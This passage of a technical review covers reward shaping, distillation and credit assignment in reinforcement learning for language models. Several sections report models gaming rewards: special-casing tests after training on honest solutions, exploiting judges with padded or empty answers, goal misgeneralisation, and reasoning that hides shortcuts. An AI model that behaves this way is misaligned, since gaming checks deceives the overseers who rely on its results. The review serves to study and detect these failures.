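Other methods keep the distillation loss but apply it selectively. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) uses a correct attempt only if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and a wrong attempt only if the teacher assigns it a lower one. Without this filter, distillation can pull the student away from a correct solution that the teacher considers less likely, or towards a wrong one that the teacher considers more likely.

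They distilled a 14-billion-parameter model into one with 1.5 billion. With answers of up to about 1,000 tokens, the average score on six benchmarks was 46.9 with the gate and 44.0 without it. With answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, the scores were 53.7 and 50.9. Both versions followed instructions less well than the original student. The gate also discards some of the most informative attempts, since a correct solution has no effect on training if the teacher assigns it a low probability.

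*On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) applies the same test to individual tokens. The experimenters also reversed the gate, training only on the tokens it would normally discard. The reversed gate did worse than plain distillation, which did worse than the normal gate. But the reversed gate still improved on the starting model, so agreement with the verifier accounts for only part of the benefit from a teacher.

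*Verify Before You Distill* (2026) tests the teacher directly. The teacher answers each problem several times, and the student learns from it on that problem only if enough of those answers pass the check. The test takes extra computation, and a teacher that can solve a problem may still misjudge an unusual attempt at it.

Shi and colleagues' method, VOPD, published in November 2026, adjusts the teacher's influence by degrees. It adds up log(π_T/π_ref) over each attempt, where π_ref is the student before training, and calculates the correlation c between these totals and the verifier's results within a group. The training target is then proportional to

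π_T^(1 + λc) · π_ref^(−λc)

with λ = 0.25. If two correct attempts have totals of 6 and 4 and two wrong ones have 3 each, c is about 0.82, and the target lies a fifth beyond the teacher on the logarithmic scale that runs from the reference model to the teacher.

These are average accuracies on the eight mathematics benchmarks. The teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model, scored 64.16 per cent:

| Method | 4B student | 1.7B student |
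|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.97% | 31.01% |
| Plain distillation | 64.71% | 50.88% |
| Distillation plus GRPO | 64.75% | 50.97% |
| Fixed step beyond the teacher | 65.25% | 52.34% |
| VOPD | 66.38% | 53.32% |

VOPD did best with both students, but it beat a fixed step beyond the teacher by only about one point. With the smaller student, the verifier had no influence in about 65 per cent of the groups, because all four attempts were right or all four were wrong. In those groups, VOPD falls back on the fixed step.

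The target also stays close to the teacher regardless of the verifier's results. The correlation c cannot go below −1, so with λ = 0.25 the target is always at least three quarters of the way from the reference model to the teacher. The student still learns mostly from the teacher, even in a group where the teacher's preferences are the exact opposite of the correct results.

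## When a denser signal is worth its cost

Denser signals are most attractive when all of a model's attempts at a problem get the same result, as happened in most groups of attempts by VOPD's smaller student. But they require extra computation, labels or design effort, and they may push the model towards the wrong behaviour. Whether they are worth adding depends largely on how much the model already learns from the outcome reward alone.

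### How much a pass/fail result can teach

A bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin. If a model succeeds with probability p, each pass/fail result carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A reward that records only success or failure gives at most 1 bit of information per attempt on average, when the success rate is 50 per cent. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the average is 0.08 bits. Each success then gives 6.6 bits because it is so unlikely, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure gives only 0.014 bits.

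GRPO can use a result only if its group contains both successes and failures:

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Groups of eight with both results | Group size for a 90% chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 99.2% | 5 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57.0% | 22 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 7.7% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.8% | 2,302 |

At a 1 per cent success rate, all eight attempts fail 92 per cent of the time. A bound in *Knapsack RL* (2025) implies that when successes are rare, the last column is about 2.3/p, where p is the success rate. Success rates of 99 and 1 per cent are equally uninformative.

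A trainer can get more information from each attempt without making the reward denser. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this by replaying parts of earlier attempts. When only one or two attempts in a group of eight succeeded, they replayed the opening of a successful one and let the model continue from there. When six or seven succeeded, they used the opening of a failed one instead. They adjusted the length of the replayed part to keep the success rate near 50 per cent, and counted only the newly written text in the update.

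On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with the method matched the best score of ordinary training in 66 hours instead of 133, and a 32-billion-parameter model roughly matched it in 173 hours instead of 268. In a mathematics test, head starts on hard problems alone reduced the number of training steps from 211 to 186, while replaying both kinds of opening reduced it to 110. The method needs at least one success to replay, so it cannot help when every attempt in a group fails.

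### Ord's comparison with pre-training

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a language model can gain from pre-training and from reinforcement learning. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. It can learn up to 16 bits from each token at first and about 3 bits once it predicts well. In reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward, a model may write 10,000 tokens and learn at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. For an agent that writes a million tokens per task, the limit is a millionth of a bit per token. Ord estimates that the move to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

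These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and even a little information can change a model a great deal. The correctness reward in R1-Zero's training supplied at most one bit per attempt, or 5.3 million bits in total (about two thirds of a megabyte), yet the model's AIME accuracy rose fivefold. This is probably because pre-training had already taught the model many ways to solve problems, and the reward only had to select among them.

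Ord suggests that models would still become very good at the tasks they train on, but that the shortage of information would leave them with fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere. Counting bits cannot confirm or refute this hypothesis, because it concerns what models learn.

Ord also notes that the value of information depends on what it is about. Rewarding each answer by its exact word count would supply several bits per attempt, but possibly none about whether the answer is correct. A teacher model can supply far more information than a verifier and still lead the student to a wrong answer.

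*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of eight finished training runs by their results adds at most three bits of information about the verifier. But one bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a poor one, so the number of bits does not limit the improvement.

Methods that only redistribute an outcome, such as RUDDER and GiGPO, are designed to use more of the information in that outcome, without adding new information about the task. VinePPO collects more outcomes by running extra continuations. Potentials, step judges and teachers add outside knowledge, which can save far more trial and error but can also be wrong.

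### How much shaping can save in theory

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, worked out what a rough guess at the value function is worth. They assume that the designer supplies a number Ṽ(s) for each state such that

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

where V* is the optimal value function. The number β, which is at least 1, allows for guesses that are too low.

Their algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, gives unfamiliar actions the benefit of the doubt by adding a bonus that shrinks each time the agent tries the action. It uses the guess to limit this optimism, scaling the bonus by Ṽ and capping the estimated value of each state at βṼ(s). The agent soon abandons an action if even this cap makes it look worse than the best one:

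r(s, a) + β · E[Ṽ(s′)] < V*(s)

It then also stops visiting any states that it can reach only through such actions.

The result concerns *regret*, the total reward the agent loses while learning, compared with an optimal policy. Over N episodes of L steps, the main term of the upper bound is, apart from logarithms,

L · βṼ_max · √(S_left · A · N)

Here Ṽ_max is the largest guess, A is the number of actions, and S_left is the number of states the guess does not rule out. The corresponding bound without a guess has L in place of βṼ_max and the total number of states in place of S_left. If the guess rules out half the states, the bound on average regret reaches a given level in half as many episodes.

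The reduction from βṼ_max may require very little knowledge. If an episode's only reward is a single 1 at the goal, guessing a value of 1 for every state satisfies the assumption with β = 1. This guess reduces the factor from L to 1, even though it contains no information about where the goal is. Information about which way to go affects the bound only through S_left.

Ruling out a small mistake requires an accurate guess. In the corridor, a step to the left loses about 2 per cent of the best possible return. Even with a perfect guess (Ṽ = V*), the test rules out that step only if β is below about 1.02. Stepping into a pit is much easier to rule out, because guessing 0 for the pit works with any β.

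In simulated mazes, Gupta and colleagues found large savings when the agent started between the goal and a long, irrelevant corridor. Savings were smaller when a single corridor led to the goal, because there was little to rule out. Very inaccurate guesses slowed learning. The theory covers tasks with few enough states to list and an algorithm that uses the guess to direct exploration. It does not show that adding a shaping reward to PPO or GRPO would save as much.

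PPO and most other widely used algorithms explore largely at random. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) proposed a measure of how hard a task is for this kind of learning, starting from a simple algorithm called GORP. At each step of the episode, GORP tries every sequence of k actions and, after each sequence, finishes the episode m times with random actions. It then keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average return and moves on to the next step.

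For an episode of L steps with A possible actions, GORP takes L² · Aᵏ · m steps in total. This equals L² · Aᴴ, where

H = k + log_A m

Here m is the smallest number of random finishes that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The *effective horizon* is the lowest H over all choices of k.

If only one sequence of L actions earns a reward, H is about L, as in an exhaustive search. If every correct action earns 1 instead, H is only about 1 + log_A L. With two actions (A = 2) and 20 steps (L = 20), Aᴴ falls from about a million to about 40, ignoring constants and logarithms. Giving the sum of these rewards at the end leaves H unchanged, because a partly correct attempt still earns more than a completely wrong one. Delay alone therefore does little harm, as in Vastola and Rajan's model.

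Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 155 deterministic tasks from Atari games and other common benchmarks. The number of steps predicted from H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula.

Predictions about shaping were less successful. On 77 shaped versions of grid tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in learning time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An older measure reached a correlation of 0.70 for DQN. For PPO, the predicted change was typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, while predicting no change was wrong by a factor of 1.3. Shaping therefore made only a modest difference to PPO in the typical task. These figures probably leave out tasks that PPO never solved without shaping, where the benefit could be largest.

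This explanation also can't account for any speedup from potential-based shaping. GORP compares complete returns, and a potential that ends at zero changes all the returns from a given state by the same amount, so H stays the same. If such a potential speeds up PPO or DQN, it must work through something GORP lacks, such as a learned value function.

### Which model should learn from the sparse reward

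Language-model developers often have a limited supply of problems with checkable answers. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, tested whether a small model should learn from these problems directly or whether a larger model should learn first and then teach it. Their procedure has up to four stages:

1. Train the larger model, the teacher, with GRPO.
2. Train the student to match the teacher's token probabilities on texts that the teacher wrote.
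3. Continue with on-policy distillation.
4. Optionally, train the student with GRPO on problems held back from the earlier stages.

The main student was Qwen3-1.7B, and the training data was a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. These are its scores without the optional fourth stage:

| Training of the 1.7B student | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student | 75.9% | 19.8% | 17.1% |
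| 8B teacher without GRPO | 71.5% | 15.0% | 10.6% |
| 8B teacher after GRPO | 79.3% | 25.2% | 20.2% |
| The same teacher, on-policy distillation only | 77.6% | 23.0% | 18.9% |
| 14B teacher after GRPO | 78.6% | 24.6% | 20.8% |
| 1.7B teacher after GRPO | 76.5% | 20.6% | 17.1% |

The teacher's own training with the sparse reward made the biggest difference. A student taught by an 8-billion-parameter teacher without that training did worse than one trained directly with GRPO. The ordering was the same when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model taught an 8-billion-parameter one. On the HumanEval programming benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 91.2 per cent after learning from a GRPO-trained teacher and 87.9 per cent after direct GRPO.

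Sang and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards suit models that can explore, and that dense teacher signals suit compressing the resulting behaviour into a smaller model. The last row of the table supports this conclusion. When the teacher was the same size as the student, distillation improved on direct GRPO by only 0.6 points on MATH-500, which is within the margin of error. Most of distillation's benefit therefore came from what the larger model had learned rather than from the density of the signal.

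Sparse rewards also became more useful to the student after distillation. After the first three stages, which used half the problems, the student scored 75.4 per cent on MATH-500. GRPO on the other half raised this to 78.5 per cent, while GRPO on the same half raised it only to 75.7. Using all the problems for the first three stages gave 79.3 per cent, so the order in which a model learns from the two signals may matter more than the exact split of the problems.

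Training with the 8-billion-parameter teacher needed fewer labelled problems than direct GRPO, but it took about four times as much computation. Direct GRPO used about 50 GPU hours. Giving the student's direct training a similar increase in computation raised its MATH-500 score only to 76.1 per cent, so extra computation alone does not explain the teacher's advantage. A developer with plenty of checkable problems and few GPUs might still reasonably choose direct training.

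### How far to trust the comparisons

A dense signal that triples the computation per update saves computation overall only if training then needs less than a third as many updates. Many studies do not report enough information to make this calculation.

Zhang audited 42 papers on credit assignment for language models and recorded what each one reported:

| What the paper reported | Papers out of 42 |
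|---|---|
| A comparison with a method that scores whole attempts | 40 |
| A test that isolates the credit method | 39 |
| Fully matched model, data and budget | 19 |
| The credit method's extra cost, as a direct figure | 21 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Most of the papers tried to show that the credit method itself made a difference. But fewer than half fully matched the model, data and budget between the new method and the baseline, and another 21 matched them only in part. If the new method used more computation, its advantage might disappear once the baseline received the same amount.

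Repeated training matters because two runs of the same method can end with different scores. Seven papers repeated only the evaluation, which measures how much one trained model's score varies but not how much luck affected its training. The experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Sang and colleagues have the same limitation. A lead of one or two points in such a study is weak evidence, but a result is more credible when it holds across several models, as it does in both of these cases.

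The 42 papers are not a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for the field as a whole. The audit also covers only what the papers reported, not the quality of their experiments. Zhang declines to rank the methods because the papers use different models, tasks and budgets.

### Success rate, task length and the cost of checking

When a model succeeds between about 10 and 90 per cent of the time on short tasks, the outcome reward is a sensible default. A group of 16 attempts will include both successes and failures at least 80 per cent of the time, and the reward doesn't rely on a judge or teacher that could distort the goal. When the model succeeds around 1 per cent of the time, curricula and replayed openings can make successes more common without changing the reward. If it never succeeds, training needs easier starting points or outside knowledge, such as a potential function,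 a demonstration or a teacher.

Longer tasks strengthen the case for precise credit because each result covers more decisions and each attempt takes more computation to repeat. Zhang asks whether a fixed computing budget should go to more attempts with crude credit or fewer attempts with precise credit, and finds no systematic answer in the literature. Zhang conjectures that precise credit becomes the better choice as tasks get longer.

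The method of estimating credit has to remain practical at that length. In an agent task with 64 equal turns, running one continuation from the start of every turn would generate about 32 times as much text as the original attempt. Resetting a software environment can add seconds or minutes to each continuation. These demands favour methods that reuse existing attempts, such as GiGPO, or that concentrate on a few decisions. CARL, one of the methods Zhang reviews, updates the model only at the decisions where the model was most uncertain. It matched full training with 72 per cent fewer gradient updates, although this does not reduce the computation needed to generate the attempts.

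The effort of checking an attempt matters separately from the effort of making one. If a program can check an answer almost instantly, the trainer can run many attempts and has less need for a judge. If each check takes a laboratory experiment or an hour of an expert's time, the trainer can use a learned judge or a well-trained teacher to extend a few reliable results to feedback on many more attempts. The trainer should still reserve some of these slow or difficult checks for the model being trained, to catch any exploitation of the judge.

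## Whether an unchanged optimum means unchanged behaviour

A dense signal that saves computation isn't worth using if the model learns the wrong behaviour from it. The theorem behind potential-based shaping guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but training rarely produces the best policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) calls the theorem a fixed-point statement, meaning that it applies only to the end point of perfect learning.

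### Four gaps between the theorem and a trained model

**Training stops early.** Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches a lift, and its second move takes it up to the goal for a reward of 1. If it goes right, it reaches a dead end and can only return to the fork. The dead end is directly below the goal, so a potential based on straight-line distance is 0.8 there, 0.2 at the fork and 0.1 at the lift.

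Suppose a Q-learning agent has a learning rate of 0.1, γ = 0.99, Q-values that start at zero, and no random moves except to break ties. Without shaping, it settles on the lift after about eight moves. With shaping, once it has gone right, it makes about 900 round trips to the dead end before it tries the lift. If it tries the lift first, the shaping penalty lowers its estimate of the lift's value, so it heads for the dead end in the next episode. Shaping here is equivalent to starting with misleading Q-values. The optimal policy is the same with and without shaping, but after 1,000 moves only the unshaped agent has learned it.

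**Several policies may be equally good.** A check of the final answer gives the same reward whether a model derives the answer or guesses and tests candidates. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this is why models take such shortcuts on science benchmarks, since guessing is always better than giving up.

Suppose a model derives the right answer in 10 per cent of attempts, guesses it in 30 per cent and fails in the rest. Any mixture of deriving and guessing that never fails is optimal under a pass/fail reward. *RL's Razor* (2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, a policy gradient with this reward ends at the optimal policy closest to the starting one in KL divergence, which here is 25 per cent deriving and 75 per cent guessing. If training with a step judge had first moved the model to 40 per cent deriving and 20 per cent guessing, the same final training would end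 at 67 per cent deriving and 33 per cent guessing, though both models would always be right. Ordinary gradient steps can widen this difference because they strengthen the more common of two equally rewarded options faster.

**Networks generalise in different ways.** *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, collecting the coin nearly always coincided with reaching the end of the level. The reward was correct and the agent behaved correctly in training, but it learned to go to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin.

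*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains how rare the situations that reveal a wrong habit can be. In its example, an agent should find the cheese in a maze. If the cheese is in the corner in 999 mazes out of 1,000, an agent that ignores it and walks to the corner earns 99.9 per cent of the reward. Preserving the optimum gives little protection against a wrong habit that is this close to optimal.

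Errors in the potential do not change the ranking of policies if the potential is zero at the end of each episode. However, the policy update can change if the critic is inaccurate or is trained on a different reward from the policy.

Suppose the agent must step away from the goal to get round a wall. Ignoring discounting, the step has a true advantage of +0.02 but lowers the potential by 0.1. A critic trained on the shaped rewards offsets this drop, because it values the next position 0.1 higher, relative to the current one, than one trained on the original rewards would. If the critic is trained on the original rewards while the policy's one-step update uses the shaped ones, the step's estimated advantage is 0.02 − 0.1 = −0.08, so training discourages the right move.

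### Which changes preserve which property

The first section distinguished four things that might stay the same: the optimal policies, the ranking of all policies, the expected update and the trained behaviour, which none of the other three guarantees. Skalse and colleagues give exact conditions for keeping the optimal policies, and also for *entropy-regularised* training, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. The table combines their results with those on rankings and updates from the earlier sections:

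| Change to the reward | Optimal policies | Full ranking | Expected update | Entropy-regularised optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping, zero at the end | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Moving reward among an action's possible next states, with the same average | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiplying by a positive constant | Same | Same | Same direction, new length | Changes, unless the regularisation grows equally |
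| Other changes fitted to the task's optimal actions | Same | May change | Changes | Changes |

To make a change of the last kind, the designer picks any function Ψ(s) as the new optimal value and sets the new reward R₂ so that

E[R₂ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. If Ψ is zero everywhere, optimal actions earn nothing on average and all others earn less. In the corridor, a small penalty for every step left would therefore be enough, even without a reward at the goal. This is a dense reward with the right optimum, but the designer has to know the optimal actions to write it.

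*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that multiplying the reward by a constant is harmless in ordinary Q-learning. With regularisation it matters, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the regularisation. In the earlier distillation example, that change raised the ideal teacher's success rate from 65 to 93 per cent.

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows that the best policy stays the same if the reward and the penalty for moving away from the reference model grow by the same factor. It also proves that this kind of regularised training has a single optimum, so no two policies tie for best. If the reference model reaches a right answer by guessing three times as often as by deriving it, training boosts both routes equally, and the trained model keeps the reference model's ratio.

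Moving reward among next states is guaranteed to preserve the optimal behaviour only while the transition probabilities stay the same. Suppose pressing a button leads to the goal half the time and to a pit otherwise, and a safe alternative is worth 0.3. One reward pays 1 for reaching the goal, and another pays 1 for falling into the pit. Pressing the button is worth 0.5 under either reward, so it is the better choice under both. If the button instead leads to the goal 90 per cent of the time, pressing it is worth 0.9 under the first reward but only 0.1 under the second, which now favours the alternative. Skalse and colleagues prove that moving reward in this way can give an action any value wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ. Potential-based shaping doesn't have this weakness, because its terms cancel whatever the transition probabilities are.

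### What rewards reinforce along the way

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimisation target. In policy-gradient training, the reward is a multiplier in the update, and the trained agent need not know of it or seek it. The reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so an agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin gets better at spotting and carrying rubbish. If the bin is also the only red object in training, the same rewards strengthen a tendency to go to red objects.

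On this view, an agent can learn different things from two signals with the same optimum, because the signals strengthen different steps on the way there. Turner also objects to relying on theorems that guarantee convergence to an optimal policy, because they require far more thorough exploration than any agent could manage in the real world, where some actions would destroy it.

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, asks for proofs or experiments and reports that the writer gwern disagrees with Turner, holding that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The clearest exceptions to Turner's claim are agents that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Turner had limited the argument to model-free policy gradients, which do not plan this way. Turner later conceded that language models already know the concept of reward when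 reinforcement learning begins. Training could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward itself.

Much of the dispute also disappears once we distinguish the training algorithm from the policy it produces. A policy gradient algorithm follows the gradient of expected return even if the resulting policy never represents reward. The shaping theorem concerns which policies maximise expected return, while Turner's argument concerns how training changes the policy along the way. How much those changes affect the final behaviour has to be tested experimentally.

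One such experiment held the outcomes fixed and varied the reasoning. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. A prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests even by writing special cases for them, and the model wrote such special cases 28 per cent of the time. The researchers kept only the honest solutions, checked them by hand, and trained the model on them without the encouraging prompt.

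After training, the model wrote special cases more often on new problems of the same kind. Training on the same honest solutions with the prompt left in place made it cheat less. The reasoning in the training examples probably explains the difference, since half of it mentioned the tests and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them. Turner, who mentored the project, thinks the result supports the 2022 argument.

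The support is only partial because the experiment trained the model to copy chosen examples instead of using a reward, and removing the prompt teaches a model to act as if the prompt were still there. The experiment also had only 146 training examples and no comparison that left out the reasoning. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which often cheated before training, cheated less after the same training, though still more than when the prompt was kept. One commenter adds that an update makes the text more likely through whatever internal computation is easiest, which may not be the one that first produced it.

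### Experiments that vary the signal or its schedule

Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, come closer to testing the shaping theorem. They trained agents with a sparse goal reward and a potential based on the distance to the goal, and varied only when the potential was active. Some agents had it throughout or never, and others gained or lost it after roughly 1/12, 2/12 or 3/12 of training. These are average scores from at least six runs each, with the three switching times in order:

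| Schedule | Robot arm | CartPole variant | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse throughout | 0 | 0.1 | 142.5 |
| Dense throughout | 64.2 | 3.9 | 139.7 |
| Sparse, then dense | 65.5, 65.7, 94.2 | 3.2, 14.6, 5.3 | 138.7, 63.4, 168.9 |
| Dense, then sparse | 0, 0, 0 | 1.6, 0.4, 1.0 | 140.8, 130.6, 142.4 |

The schedule clearly mattered for the robot arm, whose scores ranged from 0 to 94 even though every schedule had the same goal. The evidence that agents should start with the sparse reward is weaker, because only one of the three switching times beat the dense reward by much on the arm, and a different switching time did best on CartPole.

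The comparison also doesn't fully match the theorem's assumptions. The potential is highest at the goal, so the optimum may shift slightly unless the experimenters reset the potential to zero there. The agents learned from past moves stored with their old rewards, so after each switch the critic trained on a mixture of old and new rewards.

Similar effects appear in language models. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that must pass every test. In one run, the reward gave credit for each test passed for the first 100 steps, then switched to the ordinary pass/fail reward. A program that passes every test is optimal under both rewards, but the model improved faster and more steadily in this run than with the pass/fail reward throughout, when progress was slow and there were occasional setbacks.

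*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) replaced a pass/fail reward with a dense one on reasoning tasks. The dense reward led one model to combine partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the reference solutions. Another model, which started with a severe handicap, never matched the reference answer under either reward, yet its average dense reward rose to about 0.6. Measuring only exact matches would have shown no difference between its two runs.

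In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), a correct final answer could earn extra reward for matching the reference reasoning. A model that always gives the right answer with the reference reasoning is optimal with or without the extra reward, so the extra reward mostly selects among equally accurate policies. Training on answers alone made performance on *abductive* problems, which ask for the best explanation of some facts, worse than before training. Giving the reasoning a weight of 20 per cent reversed the drop.

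Denser rewards can also affect how varied a model's attempts remain. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trained models to analyse data. With outcome rewards alone, the entropy of the model's choices fell to about 0.12 after 200 training steps and the reward stopped rising. Adding step rewards kept entropy near 0.18, and the reward continued to rise. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded grew only with step rewards.

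The choice of credit method can matter even when the reward stays fixed. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) compares three methods for agents that work through a command line. GRPO improved and then lost much of its gain. GiGPO, which had few repeated states to compare, declined earlier. DepGPO assigns credit by tracking which commands used the results of earlier ones, and its reward fluctuated but stayed higher. According to the paper, these reward curves do not prove that credit assignment was the only cause.

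A larger change to the reward does not always move performance further in the same direction. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a small model scored 63.7 per cent on GSM8K after training on step rewards alone and 53.8 per cent after training on outcomes alone. After training on a mixture of the two with one tenth step rewards, it scored 49.3 per cent, lower than with either alone. Such mixtures can change the optimum as well as how training reaches it, so these results cannot separate the two effects.

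### Testing for a changed target

A designer can record the original reward separately from the added reward throughout training, on attempts that the model makes at regular intervals. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) shows why the combined total is not enough. Blending a judge's step scores with the outcome reward led the model to write long, repetitive steps that raised its average step score, while its test accuracy fell below that of plain GRPO.

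This test cannot reveal a fault that the original reward does not penalise. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined simulated humanoids trained with rewards written by language models. Nine of 67 policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, but two of the paper's authors, who watched the humanoids, judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In another task, a robot scored well on scratching a patient's itch while pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

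Reading a language model's reasoning does not always reveal that it took a shortcut. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) gives examples of plausible reasoning that hides one, and proposes cutting the reasoning short to check whether the model can already earn the reward. If it can do so very early, it may not have needed the rest of the reasoning.

The designer can collect some attempts, score each under the original and combined rewards, and look for pairs that the two rewards rank differently. This takes no further training. The analysis of VersaPRM's labels used this method and found that some wrong solutions had the highest total.

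The attempts should start from the same state, because harmless shaping can change the order of attempts that start from different states. In the corridor with a potential of −0.1 times the distance to the goal, a straight walk from ten steps away earns 0.914 originally and 1.914 with shaping. A walk from two steps away earns 0.99 originally and 1.19 with shaping. Shaping reverses the order of the two walks but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Moving reward among next states also changes individual returns but not their average, so chance can cause false alarms too.

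The test can also miss a serious exploit that later training will find, because attempts from the current policy may contain no examples of it. The empty solutions that PURE's judge scored highly are one such exploit. Adding deliberately padded, looping or incomplete attempts makes the test more demanding.

**Measure the distance between the rewards.** *EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced, first converts each reward to a standard form that removes potential-based shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of moves:

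distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites. In the first section's choice among three actions, an added reward changed their values from 3, 2 and 1 to 3, 1 and 2. The correlation between the two sets of values is 0.5, which makes the distance 0.5 too, even though the best action is the same. A large distance is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove that the optimum has moved.

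Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also ignore how an action's reward is divided among its next states. One version replaces each reward with

E[R + γV(s′)] − V(s)

where V is the value under a fixed policy, such as moving at random. This is the action's advantage, which shaping leaves unchanged. The method then rescales the advantages to a standard size and measures how far apart the two sets are.

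A STARC distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies alike. It also limits the harm from training on the wrong reward. If a new policy scores at least as high as an old one under the second reward, switching to it loses, under the first reward, at most a constant times the distance times the gap between the best and worst policies. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for one version of STARC and 0.778 for EPIC.

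Both measures are harder to use on large tasks. On a simulated arm, sampling gave a STARC distance of about 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance was zero. The estimated distance was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target and 1.71 for the exact opposite reward. The order was therefore right, but the 0.90 would have wrongly suggested that the shaped copy was not equivalent to the original. EPIC also evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike any in their training data, where *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that they can be inaccurate.

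Reward distances also don't measure how agents learn. At the fork with the lift, the true distance between the original and shaped rewards is zero, yet an agent trained on one finds the goal at once, while an agent trained on the other keeps returning to the dead end.

**It helps to test several training runs in unfamiliar situations.** The most useful situations separate the intended goal from whatever accompanied it in training. For example, if the cheese was in the corner of a maze during training, the test can put it elsewhere. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents from more than 100 training procedures and tests each in more than 250 environments it was not trained in.

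One run is not enough, because chance affects which habit an agent picks up. If one run in five learns the wrong habit, there is a 51 per cent chance that it will not appear in any of three runs, and an 11 per cent chance that it will not appear in any of ten. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) warns that reporting only the best or average score hides different strategies, so each agent's behaviour should be examined separately. Agents trained on the original reward alone should take the same tests, because otherwise a strange habit may be mistaken for an effect of the added reward when the original reward produces it too. The tests will still miss habits that do not show up in any of the chosen situations.

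**Training can finish without the added signal.** If the behaviour depends on that signal, further training on the original reward should change it. *RL Grokking Recipe* switches to the original reward after 100 steps, though the purpose was to speed up learning.

The original reward can correct only what it measures. If a model learned to guess answers or pad its solutions and now succeeds every time, GRPO no longer gets a signal, and the habit could persist through thousands more training steps.

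A drop in the score is also hard to interpret. The PIES agents in Montezuma's Revenge got worse as their bonus disappeared, and Park and colleagues' robot arm scored zero whenever its dense reward ended early. Either the bonus had taught a different goal, or the agent had not yet learned enough to reach the original reward regularly. Scores on the original reward from just before the switch help distinguish these explanations. If the agent was succeeding often, the sparse reward had enough successes to reinforce, and a later collapse points to unstable training or a policy that relied on the bonus. If it had hardly ever succeeded, the designer probably removed the bonus too soon.
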